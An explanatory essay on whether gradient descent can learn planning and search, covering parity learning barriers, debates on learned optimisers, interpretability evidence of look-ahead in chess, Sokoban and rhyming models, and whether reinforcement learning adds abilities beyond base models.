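A network can sometimes learn to stop writing out the steps. In *Learning through Internalization* (2026), a simplified one-layer transformer first learns parity with written steps, and training then gradually removes the steps until the network gives the answer directly. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) proves a similar result for a transformer with several layers. Both results concern parities that gradient methods cannot efficiently learn from final answers alone. Good parameter settings for answering in one step therefore exist, but gradient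 descent can reach them efficiently only by first learning the easier task of answering with written steps.

### The globality barrier

In many reasoning tasks, as in parity, a small part of the input does not reveal the answer. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) measures this with the globality degree. This is the smallest number of input tokens (the units a language model reads) that together give usable information about the answer to someone who also knows how often each token appears in the input. For a parity of k bits, where k is at most half the length of the string, the globality degree is k.

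In their main example, links join 2n points into either one large loop or two separate loops of n points each. The network receives the links in random order and must determine whether two given points are connected. Any n − 1 links look the same in both cases, so the globality degree is at least n. A transformer with 10 million parameters failed to learn the task within 100,000 training steps once n reached 7. Transformers with 25 million and 85 million parameters also needed a number of steps that grew roughly exponentially with n.

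Placing the links at random would have hidden the problem. With 24 random links among 24 points, a transformer was right more than 80% of the time after about 2,000 training steps, but it seemed to be using shortcuts, such as how many links each point had, instead of following the path.

Abbe and colleagues conjecture that a standard transformer can efficiently learn to beat chance on a task if and only if the task's globality degree stays constant as the input grows. Of this, they have proved only that transformers of a certain kind fail on one variant of the loop task. The general claim was still a conjecture in May 2026, when *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) discussed it.

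They also examined whether a scratchpad, which is space to write before answering, helps a transformer. The proof of failure still applies to the variant they studied if training doesn't guide what the transformer writes, but the barrier can disappear if training teaches it to write useful steps. For parity, the transformer can write the running result after each bit, so each new result depends on only two earlier values, which reduces the globality degree to 2. For the loops, it can write the path from one point to the next, which reduces the degree to 3.

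A learned procedure can still fail on problems longer than those it was trained on. After training on paths of 6 links, a transformer with a scratchpad failed on paths of 12. Abbe and colleagues fixed this by making each step depend only on the question and the previous step, so the transformer learned one reusable operation instead of a procedure of fixed length. With this change, a transformer trained on parities of up to 30 bits could solve parities of 50 to 55 bits.

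### Where stepping stones come from

Most of these theorems assume that the steps come from someone who already knows how to solve the task, and nobody knows how to do that for a pivotal act. Theoretical work from 2025 and 2026 covers less demanding sources of steps.

Including easier examples of the same task can make a hard task learnable. Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, trained a simplified transformer to follow links through a graph, rewarding it only for correct final answers. They proved that it learns to move from point to point if enough of the training examples need only a few steps, and that it can then handle longer chains than it trained on. Learning becomes infeasible when short examples are vanishingly rare. This is consistent with the failure of unguided scratchpads on the loop task, where every example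 is equally hard.

A task can also become learnable when only some of the training examples include worked solutions. Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, trained transformers to compute the parity of 50 bits. A quarter of the examples wrote out the running result after each bit, and the rest gave only the answer. The transformers learned to imitate both kinds. They wrote out the steps a quarter of the time and got the right answer, and the rest of the time they guessed and were right half the time.

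When the transformers always chose the most likely next token, their accuracy stayed at chance. A short calculation explains this. Let p be the share of examples with written steps. The first token of a written solution is always x₁, and a bare guess happens to equal x₁ half the time. So after a first token equal to x₁, the chance that the solution continues is

p / (p + (1 − p)/2) = 2p / (1 + p)

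This exceeds one half only if p is more than a third. When p is a quarter, it is 40%, so the transformer stops after one token, which is only a guess. In the experiments, the threshold was also around a third.

Reinforcement learning then solved the problem with few examples. Written solutions are always right and guesses are right half the time, so keeping only correct answers doubles the odds of a written solution, from 1:3 to 2:3. Their share rises from 25% to 40%, which is above the threshold. Even if only one example in a million had written steps, about 20 doublings would be enough. Tsilivis and colleagues proved, for a simpler model, that the recipe works efficiently unless written solutions are exponentially rare. But the useful steps were in the data from the start, and training only made the model use them more often.

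A network can sometimes learn the intermediate steps of a task without being given labels for them. Ren, Dandi and Lee (2026), in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, studied artificial data built in levels, somewhat as letters form words and words form sentences. They proved that, under mild conditions, a deep network can efficiently learn to classify such data from the final labels alone. Their proof covers a network whose layers are trained one at a time. This works because the features at each level are at least weakly detectable from the labels, so the network can learn them before the levels above.

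*Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* (2026) proves that training one layer at a time can also succeed when data come with many labels, some of which act as hints for harder ones. Any calculation that a reasonably small circuit can perform becomes learnable with a suitably constructed set of labels, though the labels people already have may not be enough.

Gradient descent can fail when the parts of a solution are worthless until all of them are in place, as with parity. The hierarchical results show that it can build deep, many-part solutions when each part improves the score a little. Whether it can learn to plan therefore depends on which kind of task planning resembles. The existence of easier examples and of written human reasoning counts against the doubters' claim that a planner's parts are useless separately.

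### Gradient descent as a universal learner

Abbe and Sandon (2020) proved in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* that if an efficient algorithm can learn a class of functions from examples, some neural network can learn it efficiently by SGD, with almost the same accuracy. The same starting network works for every function in the class. SGD can learn parity this way, but full gradient descent with a modest amount of noise cannot learn it from any starting network.

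The difference comes from training on one example at a time. Averaging over a huge batch hides the individual strings, but the gradient from a single example can reveal that example completely. The starting network in the proof contains circuits that store this information in the parameters and then run another learning algorithm. For parity, the network could solve the equations given by the examples.

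*On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) shows how what SGD can learn depends on batch size and gradient precision. Let b be the number of examples in a batch and ρ the rounding error in the gradient. If bρ is below 1/8, SGD can imitate any method that learns from examples. If b is much larger than log(n)/ρ², where n is the length of the input, SGD can do no more than a learner that can only ask for averages. With a rounding error of about one part in a thousand, the first result covers batches of up to about 120 examples, and the second requires batches of well over a million.

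This theorem rules out a simple version of the case against gradient descent. Any proof that SGD cannot learn some efficiently learnable task must make further assumptions about the network or the training. But the theorem has little practical relevance, because the designer builds a working learning algorithm into the network before training starts. SGD supplies the examples and keeps that algorithm running. Developers normally start from random parameters, which contain no such algorithm, and Abbe and Sandon see no obvious practical reason to replace a general learning algorithm with SGD.

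### What evolution can learn

Leslie Valiant asked in 2009 which functions Darwinian evolution could discover in a reasonable time. In his model, an organism responds to the conditions it meets, and its fitness is how well its responses match the best possible ones on average. A function describes these best responses, and a class of such functions is evolvable if a single mutation scheme can get close to any function in the class within a polynomial number of generations, using a population of polynomial size.

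The model matches a restricted form of statistical query learning, in which the learner can measure only how well a proposed function correlates with the target. Evolution can do no more than such a learner, because measuring an organism's fitness amounts to making one of these queries. *Robust Learning under Strong Noise via SQs* (2020) sets out Feldman's 2008 theorems, which prove the equivalence in both directions. *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (2020) explains that the proof that evolution can do as much as the learner uses an evolutionary algorithm built to simulate the learner's queries. This is another contrived construction, and real mutations need not behave that way.

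Parities are not evolvable in this model, because even learners with access to more general averages cannot learn them. But Feldman found in 2010 that evolution can learn many other functions when fitness depends on the squared error. The algorithms are monotone, meaning that performance never falls, so strictly greedy evolution can learn more than earlier examples had suggested.

If Valiant's model is roughly right about real evolution, evolution could not have learned parity by trial and error. Yet it produced people who can solve parity problems with algebra, which weakens the case for applying the parity theorems to planners. This example doesn't show how likely gradient descent is to produce such problem-solvers.

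### How far the theorems reach

The negative theorems show that a method will fail on most tasks in a family, but individual tasks in the family may still be learnable. For example, a suitable network can learn the parity if we know in advance that all the bits count.

The results also depend on how the inputs are distributed. In the three-bit example, suppose that each bit is a one only 10% of the time. Always answering 0 is now right 76% of the time, guessing from bit 1 is right 82% of the time, and guessing from bits 1 and 2 is right 90% of the time. The function is unchanged, but knowing some of the bits now makes the guess more accurate, which gives gradient descent a slope to follow.

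There is no theorem about whether gradient descent can learn planning or science. To apply the parity results to planning, someone would have to describe planning as a family of functions with a particular distribution of examples, and then show that a slightly better planner scores no better on any of the training tasks. That seems unlikely for planning in general, because planning also helps with easier problems. It is more plausible for an isolated discovery with no easier versions, no written steps and no sign of progress before the end.

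The positive theorems are just as narrow. Most of them concern small or simplified networks, artificial data and training methods that developers don't use, and several assume that someone supplies the right intermediate results. They show that gradient descent can learn long chains of reasoning when suitable intermediate steps are available, but cannot establish that such steps exist for a task nobody has solved.

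## Can a local search produce a system that searches and plans?

In early 2021, Michael Cohen (not the Cohen who studied the edge of stability) and Evan Hubinger argued about whether a local search could lead to human-level science. Their exchange is in the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a post about Cohen's paper on AI systems that learn by imitating a person. The paper's learner keeps many models of the person and asks for help when plausible models disagree about what the person would do next.

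Hubinger doubted that developers would train anything this way, because tracking a huge population of models is far less efficient than running a local search that returns one. Cohen expected that any search good enough to be part of a generally intelligent predictor would consider every model a human could think of. Hubinger replied that all those models might be in the search space, but a local search would reach only "the easiest to find model with good behavior".

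Cohen thought this would prove too much:

1. Scientists come up with many hypotheses, keep several models of the world in mind, and design experiments to choose between them.
2. An agent that finds the easiest model and then stops does none of this.
3. So if local search is as limited as Hubinger says, it cannot lead to human-level intelligence.

Even a conversation requires more than one model, since a listener has to consider two meanings of a remark before asking which the speaker intended. Cohen didn't believe the conclusion, and offered it as a reason to think Hubinger was underrating local search.

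Hubinger accepted that SGD isn't powerful enough to do science directly, but thought it "definitely seems powerful enough to find an agent which does do science". The easiest model for SGD to find might be one that considers many hypotheses whenever it runs. Hubinger pointed out that evolution produced generally intelligent predictors even though it isn't one itself.

Cohen then suggested that in a single forward pass (one run of an input through the network's layers), a network might propose several quite different models of the world, compare them and act. Gradient descent would train how the network proposes models, while the proposals themselves could jump from one model to a very different one. Cohen was less sure about Q-learning, in which a network learns to estimate the future reward of each action. Its training target is a single estimate of how good the next state is, so training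 doesn't push the network to represent several views of that state's value. Hubinger considered the difference minor, because the network has to produce its estimates before the next state occurs.

Cohen said that people would need a process much more efficient than evolution. Hubinger agreed that efficiency was the remaining question, and pointed out that SGD had already learned image classification, language modelling and complex video games with the computing power available at the time. Hubinger could imagine SGD being insufficient, but wouldn't bet on it. Hubinger's examples don't quite settle the question, because a network can classify images without searching. The reply to Cohen works only if gradient descent produces systems that search, and there is a serious argument that it usually won't.

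### Why a fixed budget might favour rules of thumb

The argument comes from Ivan Vendrov, who was answering a claim in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), which Hubinger co-wrote. Listing the right responses for a complicated task takes a lot of space, but the instruction "look for the action that scores best on this objective" may take very little. If training favours simple programs, it should therefore favour programs that search.

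Vendrov replied that a short program can be extremely slow. One of the shortest ways to sort a pack of cards is to shuffle it until it is in order, which takes about 3.6 million shuffles on average for ten cards. Human programmers like short programs because they save programmers' time, but gradient descent is constrained by the computation and memory available to the network. Vendrov's illustrative network has at most 50 steps in sequence, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of working memory. It uses the same resources whatever its parameters are, so training searches for the parameters that make the best use of them, and any computation used on rejected candidates is unavailable for anything else.

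Suppose a 50-layer chess network needs 25 layers to evaluate a position properly. To compare the positions after 30 legal moves, it would have to evaluate all of them in parallel in the remaining 25 layers, with a thirtieth of its capacity for each. It could easily play better by using all 50 layers at full capacity to evaluate the current position.

Vendrov listed several limits to the argument. It applies only to search, meaning evaluating many candidates before returning the best, and a network could pursue a goal without doing that, as a thermostat does. It is weak for tasks like random mazes, which have few regularities for rules of thumb to exploit. Evolution was also under more pressure to find compact designs, because everything had to fit in a genome.

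John Wentworth (2022) replied in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* that people had the wrong picture of search. Someone planning a trip to the grocery store uses constraints to rule out many plans without examining them, rather than generating complete plans and throwing out the bad ones. There are a dozen stores, so choosing the location can wait. The calendar is nearly full, so they choose the time first. Frozen food has to go in the freezer, so the trip should come just before going home.

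Wentworth expects efficient search to rely on two general tricks. One is to split a problem into smaller problems of the same kind, such as planning a route from Los Angeles to Seattle by first finding a route to Sacramento. The other is to solve an easier version of the problem that ignores some of the constraints, and use the solution as a guide. For example, straight-line distance ignores every obstacle but still helps a route-finder choose which roads to try. These tricks work for many goals, so a network that learned them could reuse them.

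This largely changed Vendrov's mind. Vendrov wrote in the comments that trained networks now seemed substantially more likely to contain something like a route-finding algorithm, despite the computation it requires. But Vendrov thought that splitting problems up would help mainly in recurrent networks, which run the same layers repeatedly, unlike standard transformers. Vendrov still rejected the compression argument, reasoning that if training found compact policies, people should have been able to shrink a model like GPT-3 by a factor of 10 to 100, but in practice they got about a factor of two before performance collapsed.

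Thane Ruthenis, another commenter, added that general search has an advantage in the real world, because an agent that keeps meeting new situations cannot have memorised what to do in them. Somebody else similarly argued that rules of thumb could produce a steam engine only after generations of trial and error. So the budget argument is most convincing for a narrow task that hardly changes, and gets weaker as the training problems become more varied.

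Part of the disagreement was about what "search" means. For Vendrov, a process is more search-like the more candidates it evaluates, so a human who examines a few dozen possibilities is barely searching. For Wentworth, a procedure that can produce plans for a wide range of problems is searching, however few candidates it considers. *Searching for Search* says that we don't really know what search is beyond a few textbook examples. Without an agreed definition, it is hard to test by experiment whether a network searches. It is easier to test whether the network represents future steps, whether those representations affect what it does, and whether it does better with more time.

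### Direct and amortised optimisation

The last of those questions relates to Beren Millidge's 2022 distinction between direct and amortised optimisers. For each problem x, a direct optimiser searches for the action a that maximises some score U(a, x). An amortised optimiser is trained in advance to find parameters φ that make f_φ(x) a good answer on average over many problems, so it then only has to calculate f_φ(x). The word "amortised" comes from accounting, where a business spreads a large cost over many years.

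A direct optimiser generally finds better answers with more computing time, and it can handle an unusual problem as long as it can still score the options. A purely amortised optimiser gives the same answer no matter how much time it has, and its answer to an unusual problem depends on how well its training generalises. In these terms, Vendrov's original claim was that gradient descent mostly produces amortised optimisers.

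Amortised optimisation can be very powerful. In 2024 Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a transformer with 270 million parameters on 10 million chess games, using evaluations from Stockfish, a conventional chess engine. With no programmed look-ahead, the transformer reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 in fast games against humans on the website Lichess. But Stockfish had produced those evaluations by searching through the consequences of moves, so the transformer learned from the results of a great deal of direct optimisation.

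### AlphaZero's search and its network

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, combines the two kinds of optimisation and doesn't need an expert teacher. Its network looks at a position and returns a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. Its programmers wrote a tree search that uses both. The search follows one imagined line of play after another, and at each position along the way it picks the move a with the highest value of

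Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a))

Q(a) is the average result so far of the lines that include move a, and P(a) is the network's probability for that move. N is the number of lines that have reached the position, N(a) is the number that continued with move a, and c is a constant. The first term favours moves that have led to good results, and the second favours moves that the network rates as probable but the search has rarely tried.

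Gradient descent then trains the network to match the search. For example, the network might give a queen sacrifice a probability of 5%, but the search rates the resulting positions highly and sends 480 of its 800 lines through that move, so the new target is 60%. After training on many such positions, the network suggests good sacrifices sooner, and the search spends less time on bad moves and explores good ones more deeply. The improved search then provides better targets for training the network. The network also learns to predict who won each game, which makes the search's evaluation of positions more accurate.

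Each update to AlphaZero's network is an ordinary small step, but the target for that step comes from forecasting where moves will lead. This lets AlphaZero get around one of the main limits of local testing and generate its own intermediate steps, which are slightly better players. It can do this because the program can use the rules of a board game to forecast the consequences of any move exactly, with almost no computation.

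The programmed search also matters a lot when the system plays. DeepMind rated AlphaGo Zero, a predecessor that played only Go, at 5,185 with its search and 3,055 without it. Under the usual rating formula, the network alone would be expected to score

1 / (1 + 10^((5185 − 3055)/400))

or about one point in 200,000 games. The formula isn't reliable for such large gaps, but the difference is obviously huge. Even so, the bare network was nearly as strong as the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015.

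When people cite such systems as evidence about gradient descent, it helps to separate what programmers wrote from what training found.

| System | What programmers supplied | What gradient descent found |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | The rules and the tree search | Which moves to consider and how to judge positions |
| MuZero | The tree search | The same, plus a model of the game |
| A chess network trained like AlphaZero's, playing alone | A tree search during training only | Everything the network uses to choose a move |
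| The Sokoban agents described below | A network that runs its layers repeatedly | Everything that looks like planning |

### Look-ahead inside a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess program modelled on AlphaZero. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner and colleagues (2024) removed its tree search and studied the network that suggests moves, a transformer that handles each of the 64 squares somewhat as a language model handles each word. They chose tactical puzzles with one clearly best line, where the right move is hard to find without considering what follows.

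Their main method was activation patching. They ran the network on a puzzle, ran it again on a slightly altered position, and copied the internal values for one square from the second run into the first. If the network no longer favoured the right move, those values must have mattered. They measured the effect as the fall in the right move's log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability the network gives to that move. For example, if p falls from 90% to 50%, the log-odds fall by about 2.2.

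Most squares made little difference, but the squares where pieces would land later in the best line had unusually large effects. Jenner and colleagues then found a part of the network that carries information from those squares back to the square of the first move. Switching off a single such connection did far more damage than switching off others. They also trained a probe, a small separate program that reads the network's internal values. It correctly predicted the best move two turns ahead in 92% of the positions where the network identified a single best line.

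This evidence suggests that the network uses future moves to choose the present one, but Jenner and colleagues couldn't say exactly what algorithm it runs. They followed only one line of play, so they didn't test whether the network compares alternatives, which many people would require before calling its computation search. They also picked positions that favour look-ahead, in a game that may favour it unusually strongly.

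Some of these gaps have narrowed. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and seems to consider more than one line. But this behaviour varied greatly between positions, so it would be wrong to assume that the network runs an orderly search on every move.

Even when the network looks ahead, it may not play the move it finds. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the experiments on "forgotten" puzzles, where the network seems to find the right move in its middle layers and then plays a different one. The paper supports the explanation that look-ahead worked normally in these puzzles, but the network's learned preferences about which moves usually look good overrode it. This is roughly what one would expect if gradient descent adds look-ahead to existing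 rules of thumb without removing them.

Leela's network is a difficult case for Vendrov's argument because it does a fixed amount of computation, without running in a loop, yet still looks several moves ahead. But it learned by imitating the output of a programmed search, so someone who doubts that gradient descent can discover planning could reasonably say that the network only copied the results of planning.

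### Planning in Sokoban without a planner

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes around a warehouse until each is on a target. The player can't pull a box, so one push into a corner can make a level impossible. In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues at DeepMind trained agents to play it by reinforcement learning, with no tree search, no model of the game and no planner to imitate. Their best-known network runs its three layers three times before each move and carries its internal values over to the next.

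The agents solved levels that they had not seen in training, and they solved more when the researchers made them compute for a few rounds before the first move. A fixed collection of reflexes would not benefit from the extra computation, so the improvement is evidence of direct optimisation.

In 2024, Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues trained a similar agent with only 1.29 million parameters. It sometimes walked in circles near the start of hard levels, which gave it time to compute. When they made it stand still and compute before moving, much of the circling disappeared. They could also predict its future actions from its internal values, and change its actions by changing those values.

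Thomas Bush and colleagues reported in 2025 that such an agent represents, for many squares of the warehouse, the direction in which it expects to push a box across that square. Over several rounds of computation, these directions join into routes that grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. When the researchers wrote different directions into the network, the agent often followed the new route. Taufeeque's group then worked out part of the mechanism. Some of the network's weights extend a route one square at a time, and when two routes conflict, the strength of the internal values determines which survives. Unlike a textbook search, the agent plans for each box separately and doesn't store a complete imagined state of the warehouse in any single place.

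This is the clearest evidence against the claim that a planner's parts are useless until all of them are in place. Gradient descent assembled this planner's parts with no example of planning to copy. The agents could improve gradually, since they received a small reward for each box on a target and a larger one for finishing, and some levels were much easier than others. Even a network that can extend a route by only two squares will avoid some bad pushes.

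The designers helped by providing a network that runs in a loop and has a grid-like layout matching the warehouse. The planning is also confined to Sokoban. Putting arrows on squares works very well for representing how to push boxes, but it can't represent most other plans.

### Gradient descent inside a transformer

In a second line of research, Johannes von Oswald and colleagues (2022) found a different kind of optimisation algorithm. They trained small transformers on prompts that each contained a few pairs of numbers, x and y, related by a simple rule, and the network had to predict y for a new x. The rule changed from prompt to prompt, so the network couldn't store it in its parameters and had to work it out each time.

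Suppose the rule is y = wx, and a learner starts with w = 0. One step of gradient descent on N examples gives

w = (η/N) × the sum of xᵢyᵢ

and so the prediction for a new x is

(η/N) × the sum of yᵢ(xᵢ × x)

A transformer's attention layers do something very similar. They compare the current item with each earlier item, here by multiplying x by xᵢ, and use the results to weight the information they take from those items, here yᵢ. A simplified attention layer can therefore carry out a step of gradient descent exactly, and additional layers can carry out more steps.

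If the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), the true rule is y = 2x and the step size is 0.2, the first step gives w = 1, the second 1.5 and the third 1.75. For a new x of 3, the prediction improves from 3 to 4.5 to 5.25, and the correct answer is 6.

Von Oswald and colleagues showed that some parameter settings make a network carry out gradient descent when it runs, and that training finds something close to them. A trained one-layer network made nearly the same predictions as one step of gradient descent. Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent by learning a version that corrects for the curvature of the loss.

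Gradient descent can build an optimiser inside a transformer gradually, because a single step of optimisation is close to what an attention layer already does, and each extra step reduces the error a little. One forum writer had argued that this would be prohibitively hard, because genes can encode a loop once and have it run many times, whereas each transformer layer would have to learn its own copy. The writer withdrew the argument after seeing research of this kind.

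The result is weaker evidence about large language models. The clearest experiments use simplified attention and artificial data, and Lingfeng Shen and colleagues (2023) found that a real language model, LLaMA-7B, did not learn from its prompts in the way gradient descent would. For instance, the order of the examples affected the two differently. The inner algorithm is also itself a greedy local search, and it only fits some numbers in the prompt rather than choosing actions in the world.

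### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Language models write one token at a time, but they can plan beyond the next one. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet whose first line ends with "grab it". They found that internal features for the possible rhymes "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second.

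Changing the features changed the line the model wrote. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they inserted "green", it wrote a sensible line ending in that word. In a sample of 25 poems, inserting a planned word made the model end the line with it about 70% of the time.

Training on next-token prediction can produce this because its effects are less short-sighted than its name suggests. The loss for a passage is the sum of the losses for its tokens:

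L = L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₙ

A transformer can use what it computes at one position at all later positions. Gradient descent therefore adjusts the computation at the end of a couplet's first line using the loss on every word of the second line. Storing a rhyme there may not help predict the next word, but it makes the second line's last word easier to predict, so training reinforces it immediately.

Models seem to vary in how much they use this opportunity. Wilson Wu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models in a way that stopped later words from influencing earlier computations, and the models did only slightly worse on ordinary text. They found signs that the effect grows with model size. Jatin Nainani and colleagues (2025) gave the couplet task to Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model than Haiku, and found that it improvised its rhymes. On programming problems the same model sometimes planned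 and sometimes improvised, even between similar tasks. Success at a task is therefore poor evidence that a model planned, and so is planning by a different model.

### Narrow and general planning

None of the planners researchers have found inside a single network is general in Wentworth's sense. Leela's network can't use its look-ahead to plan a trip, and the Sokoban agent would need retraining to push boxes away from the targets. Choosing a rhyme requires planning about ten words ahead. The experiments are strong evidence that gradient descent can build inner search, but a pivotal act would need planning that works across many subjects and over far more steps.

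General planning is also harder to find with these methods. Researchers could look for Leela's future moves on the squares of a chessboard, and for Sokoban plans on the map of the warehouse. Nobody has a similar list of everything a language model might plan about, so failing to find a general planner inside one would be weak evidence that the model doesn't contain one.

A language model can also spread its planning over many forward passes by writing out a chain of thought, in which each token becomes part of the input for the next. A 50-layer model that writes 10,000 tokens can perform up to 500,000 layers of computation in sequence, far more than the 50 steps in Vendrov's example. It can propose an approach, find a problem with it and go back, and it can do this for any goal that can be put into words. Programmers write the loop that feeds each token back in, but they don't write a procedure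 for choosing what to try next. The model has to learn that from examples of human reasoning or from rewards for reaching the right answer.

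## Does reinforcement learning find abilities the base model lacked?

After training a language model to predict text, developers often use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training makes its successful attempts more likely. A model cannot learn this way from a solution it never produces, so some researchers think reinforcement learning only makes the abilities of the base model (the model before reinforcement learning) more reliable. If so, training is local in a further sense, because even many updates never take the model far from what the base model could already do. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that standard reinforcement learning often stays close to the base model's abilities, but can go further when it also rewards partial success.

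### Learning from successful attempts

Reinforcement learning is simplest when a program can check the answers, as with mathematics questions or coding tasks that come with tests. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The model writes a group of G attempts at each problem, and the checker gives each attempt a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. In a widely used method called GRPO, the training program then calculates an advantage for each attempt:

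advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The right attempts get an advantage of about 1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. For each attempt, the program finds the direction in which a small change to the parameters would most increase the probability of writing that attempt again. It multiplies each direction by the attempt's advantage and adds up the results. Moving the parameters a small step along this sum, called a policy gradient, makes right attempts more likely and wrong ones less likely.

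If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero. As Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, the hardest problems therefore contribute nothing, though they are the ones from which the model has most to learn. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that a group contains at least one success is

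1 − (1 − p)^G

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a group of 64 attempts has a 47% chance of including at least one success when p is 1%, but only a 0.6% chance when p is 0.01%. In the second case, the model would need about 157 groups, or 10,000 attempts, on average to get one group with a success to reinforce.

### Is recognising a good plan enough to find one?

Commenters on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* debated in 2022 whether people who can recognise good plans can also find them. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher whose comments are collected in *All of jsteinhardt's Comments + Replies*, asked why it should matter whether good plans make up 1% of all plans or 0.00000001% (one in ten billion). Narrowing all plans down to the good ones takes about 7 bits in the first case and 33 in the second, where each bit halves the number of remaining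 candidates. Steinhardt didn't see a clear difference in kind, and thought that a way to tell good plans from bad could guide a search even when good plans were rare.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, asked how that would work if judging a single plan took ten hours of thinking about its consequences. Habryka estimated that finding one good plan would take 10⁸ samples and about 100,000 years, but left out the percent sign in the probability, which is one in ten billion. Finding a good plan would therefore take 10¹⁰ samples on average and about 11 million years, which strengthens the objection.

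Steinhardt replied that training could make progress before any good plan appeared, because people could compare bad plans and training could favour the better ones. In earlier research, a simulated robot had learned to do a backflip from people's judgements about which of two attempts looked more like one. People could also mark which part of a plan was bad, and a network trained to imitate their judgements could do much of the judging.

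Partial credit can greatly reduce the number of attempts needed, just as clicks make the ten-dial lock easy to open. If a plan has ten steps and the model gets each one right 10% of the time, it gets all ten right in one attempt out of ten billion. If a checker rewards each step separately, and the model keeps each correct step before trying the next, it needs about ten attempts per step, or about a hundred in total. At ten hours per judgement, that is 1,000 hours of work instead of 11 million years.

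Habryka answered that comparisons changed the problem, and doubted that rankings alone would provide 33 bits in a reasonable time. Some problems also have answers that are easy to recognise but almost impossible to find. A cryptographic hash function turns any input into a string of fixed length, often 256 bits. Anyone can check whether a guessed input gives the required string, but as with the silent lock, a nearly correct guess looks no better than any other. Habryka also doubted that rare successes could always grow into reliable ones. A Go program that wins one game in 100,000 may lack something it would need to win half its games, however often training reinforces the lucky win.

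Steinhardt claimed only that recognition was enough for most of the problems people meet in machine learning. Arguments from worst-case difficulty had been a bad guide before, since they would have predicted that neural networks couldn't be trained. Steinhardt also thought 33 bits was far too optimistic and guessed that the real number was probably between 1,000 and 100,000. Blind sampling is hopeless even at 1,000 bits, so Steinhardt's position depends on feedback that comes a little at a time.

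Another commenter, JBlack, worried that the judge would make mistakes. If one plan in ten billion is good and the judge wrongly approves one bad plan in a million, about 10,000 bad plans pass for every good one. Steinhardt suggested double-checking. A second check with the same error rate would reduce this to about 0.01 bad plans per good one, but only if its mistakes were independent of the first check's. JBlack expected that they often wouldn't be.

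### When base models overtake their trained versions

The main experiment on the sceptical side is in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025). It compared models before and after RLVR by pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Most of the mathematics models were versions of Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and one was a Llama model with 8 billion. The six mathematics benchmarks ranged from school word problems to the American competition AIME.

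The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, for example, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in programming and in problems with pictures. In one training run, accuracy on a single attempt at the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

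Training can raise a model's accuracy on a single attempt while lowering its chance of solving a problem over many attempts. Suppose the base model solves one problem on 50% of attempts and another on 2%, and training changes these rates to 95% and 0.1%. Average accuracy on one attempt rises from 26% to 48%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the average chance of solving a problem at least once falls from 99.7% to 61%, because the trained model usually fails the harder one every time.

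Yue and colleagues also found that the AIME problems the trained model could solve were nearly a subset of those the base model could solve. The base model assigned high probability to the trained model's answers, which suggests it would often have written similar answers itself, though this test covered only two problems. Six different reinforcement learning methods gave similar results. Increasing the number of attempts per problem during training from 8 to 32 helped slightly, but the base model still solved more problems when both models were given enough attempts.

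Distillation, in which a model learns to imitate the written reasoning of a stronger model, gave a different result. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every number of attempts tested. Gradient descent makes the parameter changes in distillation too, and it could teach the model new ways to reason when the examples contained them. The limit that Yue and colleagues found therefore seems to come from the attempts the model had to learn from, rather than from gradient descent.

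### What pass@k can and cannot show

Guessing doesn't explain the result, although a high pass@k can come from lucky guesses, especially in mathematics, where a wrong argument may end in the right number. Yue and colleagues checked for this by reading solutions to the hardest problems. On the school problems that models solved in fewer than 5% of attempts, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 it answered correctly, and the trained model for 23 of 25. In programming, passing all the tests by luck is very hard.

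Deciding how many attempts should count is harder. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even a program that picked words at random would write a correct solution given an astronomical number of attempts. If any chance of success counted as ability, almost every model would have almost every ability. The paper's comparison is informative because it stops at realistic numbers of attempts, such as 128 or 1,024.

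Those numbers are realistic for one competition problem, but not for a long task. Suppose training only raises the chance of getting each step right from 10% to 90%. With 22 attempts at a single step, the base model has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once, which matches the trained model's chance on one attempt. On a task with ten such steps and no feedback until the end, the base model has a one in ten billion chance of success per attempt, while the trained model has a 35% chance. An improvement that looks like sharpening on short problems can therefore make a long task possible in practice.

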